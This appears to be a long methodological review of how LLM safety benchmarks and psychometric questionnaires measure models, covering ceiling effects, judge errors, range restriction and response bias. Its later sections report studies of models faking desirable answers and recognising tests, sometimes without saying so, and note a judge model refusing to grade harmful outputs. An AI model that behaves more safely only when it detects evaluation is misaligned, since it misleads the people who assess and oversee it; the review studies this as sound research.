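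Reducing a ceiling effect requires items that are difficult for the safest models, and making a test harder on average may not provide them. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench, reports scores from 0.17 (Mistral Large) to 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). Its new prompts are harder on average than the old ones, but scores fell most among the more compliant models, which spread out the scores at the lower end.

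### Hidden differences on Anthropic Red Team

Without new items, researchers can only look for differences in the responses they already have. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can be used to find them. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of their 77 models have safety scores above 0.95, yet the fitted trait levels (θ) of these models range from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, the 19 models that score between 0.95 and 1.00 also have widely spread θ values. SimpleSafetyTests shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and WMDP have no model above 0.95.

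A wide range of θ is by itself weak evidence that a benchmark separates the models. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between θ and the safety score is at least 0.97, so θ ranks the models in mostly the same order as their scores. The logistic curve stretches the distances between models near the top. We have to check the number of failures to find out whether the order is real.

Spagliardi and colleagues use the example of two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999. On 1,000 items, that is 43 unsafe responses against 1. If both models were equally likely to fail, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion comparisons. Scores of 0.998 and 0.999, by contrast, mean 2 failures against 1, which is the most even split possible for three failures. A model would need at least 8 failures, a score of 0.992, to differ from the one at 0.999 at the usual 5% significance level,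 assuming that the two models fail on different items. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 items, 8 failures would mean a score of 0.92.

The standard errors of the top estimates would show how many of the 67 models the test can separate. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for them but don't report the values. The formula adds 1 to the test information to account for the standard normal prior, so the standard error can't exceed 1, even if the items provide no information.

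This prior fits the cohort badly. It implies that about 12% of models lie above 1.19, but on Anthropic Red Team at least 87% do, so it pulls the top estimates down. At the final estimate, the 2PL predicts θ more failures than were observed, with failures weighted by item discrimination. If all items had a = 1, the 2PL would predict about seven failures for a model with one observed failure and an estimate of 6.06. For a model with 43 failures and an estimate of 1.19, it would predict about 44, so the prior would hardly matter.

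A simplified example shows how poorly a benchmark can separate models near its maximum score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 identical items with discrimination a = 1, and their difficulty is set so that a model that fails one item gets a trait estimate of 6.06. A perfect score then gives 6.19, and two failures give 5.94. The standard error is about 0.35, almost three times either gap, and it would be larger without the prior.

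Real items differ in discrimination, so the 2PL can also separate models with the same number of failures. Near the ceiling, however, that separation depends on which one or two items each model happened to fail. Few other models failed those items, so the items' discrimination is hard to estimate.

Spagliardi and colleagues have some evidence that the ranking is more than noise. On Anthropic Red Team, 51 items chosen to suit each model reproduced the full-benchmark ranking of ten held-out models with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for random items. But the 51 items are part of the full benchmark, so the same responses count on both sides of the comparison. A better test would rank the 67 high scorers on one half of the items and check the order on the other half. For now, their claim is convincing for models at opposite ends of the high-scoring group, but not for adjacent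 models at the top.

### Judge errors and the false ceiling

So far, every recorded failure has counted as real, but judge errors can create a false ceiling. If a judge wrongly marks even 0.5% of safe responses as unsafe, a model that never responds unsafely will still have about five failures per 1,000 items and an average score of 0.995.

A few models will score above it by chance. A faultless model has only a 4% chance of at most one recorded failure, but among 20 faultless models, there is a 56% chance that at least one will do this well. With this judge error rate, a score of 0.999 at the top of a leaderboard could therefore be due to chance, and judge errors could entirely account for the order of the models just below. This assumes that errors are independent. Errors that recur with a certain kind of response would favour some models over others.

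Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If s is the true share of safe responses, q₁ the chance that the judge recognises a safe response and q₀ the chance that it recognises an unsafe one, then

expected score = s·q₁ + (1 − s)(1 − q₀)

With s = 1, this reduces to q₁, the false ceiling. The formula also implies that the judge multiplies the gap between two models by q₁ + q₀ − 1, known as Youden's J. A judge that misses half of all unsafe responses roughly halves every difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, a judge that passes every response. All models then score 100%, a ceiling caused by the judge rather than by the items or the models.

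Judges' measured error rates are often well above 0.5%. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) checked its judge against 624 labelled responses. The judge marked 6 of 258 safe responses as harmful, or 2.3%, and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the judge marked 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe, almost 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless content, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention. Neither false-positive rate applies directly to another benchmark, because an ordinary short refusal is easier to judge than many of the responses in a validation set.

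The pattern in *SARSteer* matters for rankings, though, because a model that explains its refusals may collect many more false failures than one that simply declines. If the same errors occurred on Anthropic Red Team, even the difference between 43 failures and 1 could partly reflect writing style. Reading the 43 responses would show whether it does.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on Chinese safety questions and found that 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the plain versions were unsafe. For the safest model, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 2% would report about two false failures for every real one. They also compared seven judges on disguised versions of the questions and found that none was best both at catching unsafe responses and at passing safe ones. All seven missed more unsafe responses when the disguise was an acrostic, which spells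 out its message in the first characters of the lines. Using a stricter judge lowers the highest score a safe model can get, because more of its safe responses are marked unsafe, but a more lenient judge misses more real failures.

Judge models can also refuse to grade harmful outputs, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did in a study by Kaiyom and colleagues. On HarmBench responses from DBRX, one of the least safe models in the study, it returned a usable grade for only 73%. If researchers drop the ungraded responses, they may remove the worst ones and raise the model's score. Kaiyom and colleagues instead averaged grades from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If only the highest grade counts as safe, a lower grade from either judge makes the response a failure, even if the other judge rated it safe.

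Researchers can correct scores for known error rates by solving Fiedler's formula for s:

s = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.995 and q₀ = 0.99, the correction changes a score of 0.992 to 0.997 and a score of 0.998 to 1.003, which is impossible and shows that the correction has reached its limit. The correction also requires very precise estimates of the error rates. A judge that makes no mistakes on 258 safe responses could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%. It takes about 600 safe responses without an error to show that the rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

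Researchers also can't assume that a judge has the same error rates for every model. On biology exam questions, Fiedler found that J for the same judge was 0.09 with answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. His simulations show that applying shared error rates to two such models can make the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. These figures come from factual questions and may not apply to refusals, but the *SARSteer* result suggests a similar problem with safety judges.

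### An upper limit in the item response model

Under the 2PL, the chance of a safe response approaches 1 as θ rises, so the formula leaves no room for a judge that sometimes fails a perfectly safe model. The four-parameter model (4PL) adds a lower limit c and an upper limit d for each item:

P(safe response) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The upper limit is also called the upper asymptote. With a judge that wrongly fails 0.5% of safe responses, d would be 0.995.

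This limit changes how much a single failure counts. Suppose a model at θ = 3 fails an easy item with a = 1.5 and b = −2. Under the 2PL, the failure adds a slope of −1.5 to the log-likelihood at that point, which pulls the estimate down. Under the 4PL with c = 0 and d = 0.995, it adds only −0.15, because an error by the judge is now the more likely explanation. An occasional false failure therefore lowers a very safe model's estimate much less under the 4PL.

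Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 4PL to their eight benchmarks, and it did worse than the 2PL on all of them by both of their criteria, which weigh fit against the number of parameters. On the Akaike criterion, the 4PL was worse by 400 points on Health-ORSC and by 5,756 on OR-Bench-Hard. On several benchmarks it even fitted less well than the three-parameter model. The three-parameter model is just the 4PL with d = 1, so the 4PL can't fit less well at its true optimum, and the fitting procedure must have failed to find the best values. The researchers were estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from the responses of about 170 AI models. The estimate of an item's upper limit depends almost entirely on whether any of the few AI models far above its difficulty happened to fail it.

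The result shows that the data could not support a separate upper limit for every item, not that the judges were free of errors. A single limit for all items scored by the same judge would be far easier to estimate, and researchers could set it from hand-labelled responses, but it would still miss errors that depend on a model's style.

### Items that every model passes

At a ceiling, many items have no failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues excluded items on which all models scored the same, which is partly why their item count fell from 5,255 to 5,067.

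An item that every model passes has no finite difficulty estimate, for the same reason that a perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The item also can't help compare the models in the cohort, since they all pass it.

Whether an item separates models depends on which models are in the cohort. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues restricted one analysis to 134 models, responses still varied on 5,055 items but no longer varied on 12 others, where all the variation had come from the excluded models.

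The same thing can happen in reverse when a worse model arrives. Suppose 192 models have normally distributed trait levels with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all of them pass an item with a = 1.5. The item's difficulty is then probably below about −3.4, so it would be most informative about models more dangerous than almost any in the cohort. If the researchers have deleted the item, a new model of that kind would still get a low estimate because it would fail many of the remaining items, but that estimate would be less precise. Items that every model fails could likewise one day separate models safer than any in the cohort. It is better to leave both kinds out of the calibration but keep them in the item bank, give them to new models and report any change.

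Removing items that every model passes can also lower a model's safety score without helping the test distinguish between models. If every model passes 900 of 1,000 items and one model fails 20 of the other 100, that model scores 0.98 on the full set and 0.80 on the 100 items that remain. The second score looks further from the ceiling, but the models are still compared on the same failures.

### Signs of a ceiling

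Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish confidence intervals and the spread of scores among the top models. For a safety test, evaluators can run several more checks, most of them with data they already have. Truly identical models would produce many of the same results as a ceiling effect, so only the last check in the table can distinguish the two.

| Check | Result that suggests a ceiling effect |
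|---|---|
| Count failures instead of comparing percentages | The top models differ by only a few failures |
| Compare item difficulties with the models' trait levels | Few or no items are as difficult as the top models are safe |
| Estimate θ again with a wider prior | The top estimates move a lot and the others hardly change |
| Rank the top models on two separate halves of the items | The two orders have little in common |
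| Read the top models' recorded failures | Many are safe responses that the judge marked wrongly |
| Give the top models harder items that measure the same disposition | Their scores spread out by more than chance allows |

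## Range restriction: what too little variation does to reliability and correlation

Range restriction occurs when the models in a study vary less on the trait than the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. It depends on which models are tested, whereas a ceiling effect also depends on whether the items are hard enough for them. Either problem can occur without the other. The table below gives the reliability of the safety score when four hypothetical cohorts take the 20-item test from the earlier examples (a = 1.5, b = −1).

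| Average trait level of the cohort | Trait SD of 1 | Trait SD of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, where the items are most informative | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 2, three units above the items' difficulty | 0.69 | 0.05 |

A cohort with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has range restriction without a ceiling. The items suit these models well, and the standard error is about 0.30, the lowest the test can achieve. Reliability is still poor because the models differ by no more than the measurement error. In a cohort with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the models vary enough but reach the test's ceiling, so harder items would separate them.

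### The two formulas

Let u be the standard deviation of scores in the restricted group divided by the standard deviation in the full population. If we set the population variance of the scores to 1, a test with reliability ρ has an error variance of 1 − ρ. Restriction removes true differences between models but leaves the measurement error as it was. In the restricted group, the error is therefore still 1 − ρ, but the total variance is only u²:

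restricted reliability = 1 − (1 − ρ)/u²

The formula for a correlation r between a test score and some behaviour follows from the regression line. With both variables standardised, the line has slope r, and the variance around it is 1 − r². If restriction changes neither, the covariance in the restricted group is ru² and the variance of the behaviour is 1 − r² + r²u². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

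restricted correlation = ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

| u | Reliability, 0.90 in the population | Correlation, 0.60 in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

At u = 0.4, a questionnaire that accounts for 36% of the variance in behaviour across the population accounts for only 8% in the group studied, which is a correlation of 0.29. In a sample of 11 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.38 to 0.76, so a researcher could easily report that the questionnaire predicts nothing.

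### Direct and indirect selection

Direct selection acts on either the trait or the score that represents it. The correlation formula is exact for selection on the score, such as keeping only models above a questionnaire cut-off. The reliability formula is exact for selection on the trait, because errors in the score then don't affect which models are selected. Safety training is closer to selection on the trait, because it changes how models behave rather than selecting them by score. Selection on the trait lowers the correlation further. With a reliability of 0.90 and u = 0.4, a correlation of 0.60 drops to 0.13, compared with 0.29 for selection on the score, because the true differences shrink to about a quarter of their former size while the error stays the same.

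Testing only released models is indirect selection. Developers decide on a release using their own safety tests, the model's usefulness and its cost, and some of these are related to both the questionnaire score and the behaviour. Call the release criterion z, the questionnaire x and the behaviour y, and let k = 1 − u², where u is now the ratio of standard deviations for z. If the relations are linear, then

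restricted correlation = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz·k) / √((1 − r_xz²·k)(1 − r_yz²·k))

Suppose the release criterion correlates 0.7 with both the questionnaire and the behaviour, and selecting models for release reduces the criterion's standard deviation to 40% of its original value. The questionnaire scores keep 77% of their standard deviation, but a population correlation of 0.60 between questionnaire and behaviour falls to 0.32 among released models, and a population correlation of 0.30 becomes −0.19. Indirect selection can therefore weaken a correlation or even reverse its sign while the questionnaire scores keep most of their spread.

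### Thorndike's correction

A researcher who knows u can solve the correlation formula for the population value. Psychometricians call this Thorndike's correction, after Robert L. Thorndike, who worked on selecting people for jobs and training:

population correlation = r′/√(u² + r′²(1 − u²))

Here r′ is the correlation in the restricted group. The correction assumes that selection acted directly on the score, that a straight line relates score and behaviour over the whole range, and that the behaviour varies equally around that line at every score. When selection is indirect, the corrected value can be well below the correlation in the unrestricted group. In the release example, the correction raises 0.32 only to 0.40.

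The researcher also needs the population's standard deviation, and so must decide what the population is. For a job test, it is usually the applicants. For AI models, it might be all released models, all models including those without safety training, or every model that a developer could plausibly train. Each choice gives a different u and so a different corrected correlation.

The correction also fails when a ceiling, rather than selection, narrows the spread of scores. Suppose two cohorts take the 20-item test, both with a trait standard deviation of 1, but the first has a trait mean of 0 and the second, safer cohort has a mean of 2. If the trait correlates 0.60 with some behaviour in both cohorts, the score correlates 0.53 with it in the first and 0.36 in the second. The second cohort's scores crowd together near 100%, so their standard deviation is only 27% of the first cohort's. A researcher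 who mistook this for range restriction would correct 0.36 to 0.82, well above the trait's own correlation with the behaviour. The reliability formula would give about −0.7 for the second cohort, which is impossible, when the actual reliability is 0.69.

Both formulas fail because the ceiling changes quantities they assume are constant. The reliability formula assumes that random error in the score is fixed, but this error shrinks near 100%. The correlation formula assumes that the slope of the regression line is fixed, but the line becomes steeper because models that differ a lot in the trait now differ only slightly in score. In this example, a given difference in score corresponds to a difference in behaviour about 2.5 times as large as in the first cohort.

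### Do questionnaires predict what models do?

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, investigated why earlier studies, including one by some of the same researchers, had found little connection between models' self-reports and their behaviour. They gave 11 models a standard questionnaire on the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as openness and neuroticism, and compared it with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which asks about attitudes and intentions towards one specific act, such as turning over cards carefully in a game. The behavioural tasks measured risk-taking in that game, sycophancy (giving in to another person's opinion on a moral dilemma), honesty about confidence in factual answers, and stereotyped word associations.

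When a model filled in the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, its stated intentions correlated 0.22 with risk-taking and 0.47 with sycophancy. For honesty, its stated attitude correlated 0.67 with behaviour. The best Big Five correlations on these three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none differed reliably from zero.

The researchers calculated correlations within each model, testing whether its self-report and behaviour changed together across 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The relevant range is therefore how much one model's answers vary across these settings, which could be narrow even if the 11 models were very different from one another. In people, broad traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. A correlation of 0.20 would fall to 0.07 if the standard deviation were about a third of its usual size, so a near-zero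 result might reflect a weak, human-like relation measured over a narrow range.

Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether a lack of variance explained the Big Five result and concluded that it did not. In the same-conversation data, no Big Five scores lay at the floor or ceiling, and differences between models made up 24% to 52% of the variance. The checks rule out a pile-up of scores at the ends of the scale, but range restriction can also bunch scores in the middle. Differences between models also don't show that each model's scores varied enough to show a correlation within that model.

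The share of the scale in use is also a poor guide, because it doesn't show how large the differences between scores are compared with the measurement error. The two honesty measures covered only 13% and 23% of their possible range, yet honesty gave the strongest correlation.

Cronbach's alpha is more informative here because Kocielnik and colleagues calculated it within each model, across settings. The median alpha across models was between 0.69 and 0.85, depending on the trait. Most models' Big Five answers thus varied consistently across settings, which random noise would not produce. GPT-4o mini was an exception, with hardly any variation in its answers and an alpha near zero. For that model, a zero correlation is almost no evidence about whether the questionnaire works.

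The two questionnaires also weren't compared over equal ranges. Each planned-behaviour questionnaire came in two versions that asked about opposing policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain, which spread out both the self-reports and the behaviour. After questions about independent judgement, 99.7% of the sycophancy scores were zero, so the correlation of 0.47 depended on the contrast with the deferring version. When the researchers instead correlated the shift in intention between the two versions with the shift in behaviour, the result for sycophancy was −0.02. For risk-taking, the correlation rose to 0.46. Big Five items mention no policy, so that questionnaire had no comparable source of variation. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and regard it as part of what makes a specific questionnaire useful.

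Prompting models to play one of 30 characters partly tested whether a wider range would help. It roughly doubled the standard deviation of Openness scores within models, but in separate conversations it also put 48.2% of these scores at the top of the scale, so Openness had a ceiling despite varying more. If range restriction had been hiding a relation with behaviour, the correlation should have grown. The correlation between Openness and risk-taking in the same conversation rose by 0.16, but the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.39, and this was one of 16 comparisons. The characters increased the spread of planned-behaviour scores by only 12% to 27%, so the fact that they did not restore lost correlations there is weak evidence about the effect of range.

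Between models, however, higher average Neuroticism was associated with less risk-taking, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63 in the expected direction. Openness was related to stereotyped associations just as clearly, but in the opposite direction to the one theory predicts. With only 11 models, neither result is secure. The claim that the Big Five "does not predict behaviour" is well supported for changes within a model under these settings, but much less so for differences between models.

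### When a small spread makes an effect look larger

A small spread weakens correlations, but it can inflate an effect size that is divided by the standard deviation. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models only the sex of a job candidate they had supposedly just hired, then asked them to rate the candidate's personality. They ran this 400 times for each sex in each of four languages. Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings of women and men divided by the standard deviation, reached 2.04 for emotionality when Claude answered in Korean, compared with 0.41 among Korean people describing themselves.

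The researchers suspected that Gemini's lower d values, from 0.64 to 0.81, might partly reflect range restriction, because its ratings varied little between runs. They compared standard deviations and recalculated the effects in two other ways, including the raw difference in ratings. Gemini still came out below Claude and GPT, and they concluded that range restriction alone did not explain the differences, though they could not fully rule out compression. For Gemini, their figures are stronger evidence against range restriction than this conclusion suggests. Averaged over the four languages, its standard deviation was 0.258, the same as GPT's and almost the same as Claude's 0.256. For a given raw difference, a smaller standard deviation would also raise d rather than lower it.

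Spread does affect the audit's most striking number. Multiplying d by the standard deviation gives the raw difference, which for Claude is about 0.41 points on a five-point scale in both English and Korean. Claude's d rises from 1.49 in English to 2.04 in Korean entirely because its answers in Korean are more uniform. Spread also complicates the comparison with people, because the human standard deviation measures differences between individuals, while Claude's measures variation across repeated ratings of one imaginary candidate. If Koreans' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, their raw difference would be about 0.2 points, and Claude's would be about twice as large, even though its d is about five times theirs.

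### Response bias as a rival explanation

All of this assumes that the questionnaire measures a trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), however, argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that differences between models' scores mostly reflect a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question.

Their method relies on reverse-keyed items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious respondent might average 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items, while a respondent who tends to agree with any statement might average 4 on both. Half the difference between the two averages estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint, which is 1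 for the anxious respondent and 0 for the other. Half the sum of the averages, minus the midpoint of 3, estimates the bias toward agreeing, which is 0 for the anxious respondent and 1 for the other.

Trait differences across a group move the forward-item and reverse-item averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. The covariance of the two averages therefore equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If forward and reverse items are equally noisy and the noise is small, the share of systematic variance due to bias is (1 + c)/2, where c is the correlation between the two averages.

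Meyer and colleagues applied this to 20,993 people and 56 models that had taken the same 300-item Big Five questionnaire. In people, c ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, so the estimated share of variance due to bias was 9% to 16%. In models, c ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and the estimated share was 81% to 90%. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 when those models were excluded. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

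The same bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the average correlation between items fell steeply as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people). Models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments where nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, while the correlation between items was close to zero on balanced instruments. The pattern held under ten ways of presenting the questions and in both smaller and larger models.

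Bias can weaken a questionnaire's correlation with behaviour about as much as range restriction does. Suppose the trait correlates 0.60 with some behaviour, and 85% of the variance in a one-directional questionnaire comes from a bias unrelated to that behaviour. The score will correlate 0.60 × √0.15 = 0.23 with the behaviour, close to the 0.29 produced by restriction at u = 0.4. But restriction lowers alpha to 0.38, while bias leaves it high. If a one-directional questionnaire has high alpha but no relation to behaviour, that is therefore a reason to suspect bias.

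### Too little variation or no trait

The bias share is a ratio, so too little trait variation raises it even if models are no more biased than people. If bias makes up 13% of the variance in people, reducing the trait's standard deviation to 0.4 of its size would raise the share to 48%. A share of 85% would require a reduction to about 0.16, so range restriction would have to be extreme to explain the result alone.

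Both causes seem to contribute. In the data from Meyer and colleagues, models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale rather than at the favourable end, where they would be if models uniformly gave socially desirable answers. Their biases also vary widely, in both directions. But the ten proprietary models had as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. A lack of trait variation may matter more for these models, although ten are too few to be sure.

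Longer balanced tests can detect small trait differences. If reliability is 0.38 because models differ only slightly, a test with five times as many comparable items should have a reliability of about 0.75, and a second set of such items should rank the models in largely the same order. If the items measure no trait, adding more will not produce a stable order. Adding items that are all keyed in the same direction doesn't help, because they also measure response bias more precisely.

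A longer test can't show whether an instrument fails to measure the trait or the cohort's members all have the same trait level, because the scores contain no trait variance in either case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need respondents that differ on the trait for a known reason, such as models deliberately steered towards unsafe behaviour. A valid questionnaire should give these respondents different scores, with responses to forward and reverse items moving in opposite directions.

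The character prompts used by Kocielnik and colleagues come close to such a test. They raised the average alpha to between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in people, on a questionnaire with 19 reverse-keyed items out of 44. A habit of agreeing is unlikely to produce such values when so many items are reverse-keyed, so the questionnaire can apparently register differences between characters. But behaviour in separate conversations did not match the self-reports any better than before. The questionnaire most likely measures how a model describes the character it is playing, which may have little to do with what the model does. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the instruments or the models are at fault, and they warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may have no clear meaning for a language model.

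Refusal benchmarks can have the same flaw as a questionnaire whose items are all keyed in the same direction. If every request is harmful, a general readiness to refuse can produce a high alpha. The harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard can serve as the reverse-keyed items. Across models, a positive correlation between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones would suggest that the models differ in judgement. A strongly negative correlation would mean they differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

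## Why safety-trained models score at the benign end

A high safety score can come from a safe disposition, but it can also have at least four other causes. Models may choose answers that look good, or behave more cautiously because something in the prompt suggests a test. Their training data may have included the test items, or the scoring may reward every refusal. Several of these can affect the same model at once.

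Adding one term to the 2PL shows where each cause enters:

P(safe score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ + δ − b)))

Here δ (delta) is any extra caution a model shows only while someone is assessing it. Effective safety training raises θ, while desirable answering and test recognition raise δ. Leakage lowers b, but only for models that trained on the item. Lenient scoring changes which responses count as safe. A single test measures only the combined effect, so a model with θ = 3 and no extra caution gets the same score as one with θ = 1 and δ = 2. Researchers have to vary the items, the setting, the format or the scoring to separate these causes.

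### Training changed the disposition

If safety training changed what models tend to do, safe behaviour should continue on new items, in other formats and in ordinary use. One way to check is to compare models before and after training. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six small open models, trained only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, under different system prompts and temperatures.

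The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues put the difference in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations, but that figure is a coefficient from a logistic regression that uses trait scores to predict whether a model is tuned. It means that each additional standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that a model is tuned by about 4.4, with the other traits held constant. The direction of the change is clear, but this coefficient doesn't measure its size.

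The tuned models' answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. Agreeableness was the only trait without a significant drop. This looks like range restriction caused by training. A 40% drop corresponds to u = 0.6 in the previous section, which would lower a reliability of 0.90 to 0.72. However, the measure pools differences between the six models with differences between repeated runs of each model. If tuning mainly made each model more consistent from run to run, reliability would rise instead. Some of the change may also reflect tuned models' greater ability to fill in a questionnaire, since a pre-trained model may continue the text with almost any number.

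These findings all concern self-descriptions. Han and colleagues ran their behavioural tasks only on tuned models, so they could not compare behaviour before and after tuning. Among the tuned models, about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported mismatches between self-descriptions and behaviour. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, rated itself 2 out of 5 on extraversion but scored 5 when other models judged its written responses to short scenarios.

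Results on harder tests are better evidence of a changed disposition. In the Future of Life Institute's list, GPT-5 stayed above 0.9 on HarmBench and AIR-Bench. A model that had only learned to refuse the bluntest requests would be unlikely to score that high. Grok 4 scored 0.40 on both, so a general change in disposition is a much less likely explanation for its high score on Anthropic Red Team.

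### Models give desirable answers

Socially desirable responding means answering to look good rather than to describe one's behaviour. If it explains the scores, models should score as more benign when a questionnaire's purpose is apparent, but their behaviour should not change to match.

The first part of this prediction held for an earlier generation of models. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and started a new session for each batch. GPT-4's average neuroticism score on a five-point scale fell from 2.87 with one item per session to 2.02 with 20, while its scores on the four favourable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The shift averaged 1.20 human standard deviations in the desirable direction across the five traits.

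GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality questionnaire from only five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one changed its answers about as much as showing it five items together. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which is evidence that the answers were not memorised. Reversing the wording of every item reduced the change in GPT-4's answers from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with any statement may have contributed.

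Meyer and colleagues later found that models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale. This seems to conflict with a tendency to give favourable answers, but the result may depend partly on how researchers present the questionnaire. When GPT-4 saw one item per session, its scores were also fairly close to the midpoint, between 2.87 and 3.64. The favourable profile emerged when it saw several items together.

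In human testing, a common defence against faking is the forced-choice format, which asks respondents to choose between statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried it on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles, rating 60 statements one at a time and comparing the same statements in 30 pairs. The statements in a pair described different traits, and their desirability ratings differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. The models completed both formats twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

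With single ratings, the instruction to impress significantly shifted scores in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. However, after the correction for multiple tests, a shift had to be about half its standard deviation across personas to reach significance, so some of the other 41 may be large enough to matter.

The paired format works by subtraction. In the item response model that Okada and colleagues used, each statement has an appeal equal to its discrimination times the respondent's trait level, and the answer depends on

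(a_right·θ_right − a_left·θ_left) / √2

If a tendency to give impressive answers adds equally to the appeal of both statements in a pair, its effect cancels out. A real improvement can cancel out too. If training raised every desirable trait by one unit and the paired statements had similar discriminations, the model would answer almost as before. Matched pairs can therefore show which of a model's traits are stronger, but they provide little evidence about whether an overall favourable profile is real.

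The pairs also recovered the personas' assigned profiles less well than single ratings did, although most correlations were at least 0.50. The weaker recovery may be partly because the paired format yields half as many answers as single ratings (30 versus 60).

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) studied faking in both directions on the Dark Triad traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation for personal gain), narcissism and psychopathy. For each trait, seven models chose among four responses in about 1,000 situations. The score was the share of choices that expressed the trait, so low scores are benign. In the baseline condition, the researchers told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the other conditions, the researchers described a job selection or a court assessment in which making a good or bad impression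 would be an advantage, but didn't tell the models how to answer.

Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when a good impression would help, especially in the job setting. Psychopathy scores had little room to fall because most were near zero at baseline. A model that chooses the psychopathic response in 2% of situations can lower that rate by at most two percentage points, however strongly it reacts to the setting. Mistral Large 3, which started higher, dropped substantially. A small shift from a near-perfect baseline is therefore no evidence that the baseline answers were not faked.

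When the researchers told the models to present themselves as ruthless for a leadership job, most raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points. Their low baseline scores therefore don't reflect an inability to choose higher-scoring responses. But the models were following instructions, so the high scores are weak evidence of how they behave unprompted.

Both 2026 studies show that models can adjust their answers when someone asks them to or hints that they should. Salecha and colleagues came closer to showing that models do this unasked, but they tested older models and didn't measure behaviour.

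### Models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If this ability explains high safety scores, models should refuse the same request more often when it looks like part of a test.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this ability in six open models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user conversation more than 70% of the time. Probes could also separate the two in models without instruction tuning, and did so better after the first stage of tuning. However, the test prompts came from published benchmarks and the others from real chats, so the probes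 may partly detect differences in topic and style.

At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model recognized a test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention one. Monitoring what models write can therefore miss recognition that they do not express, a risk that *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also describes.

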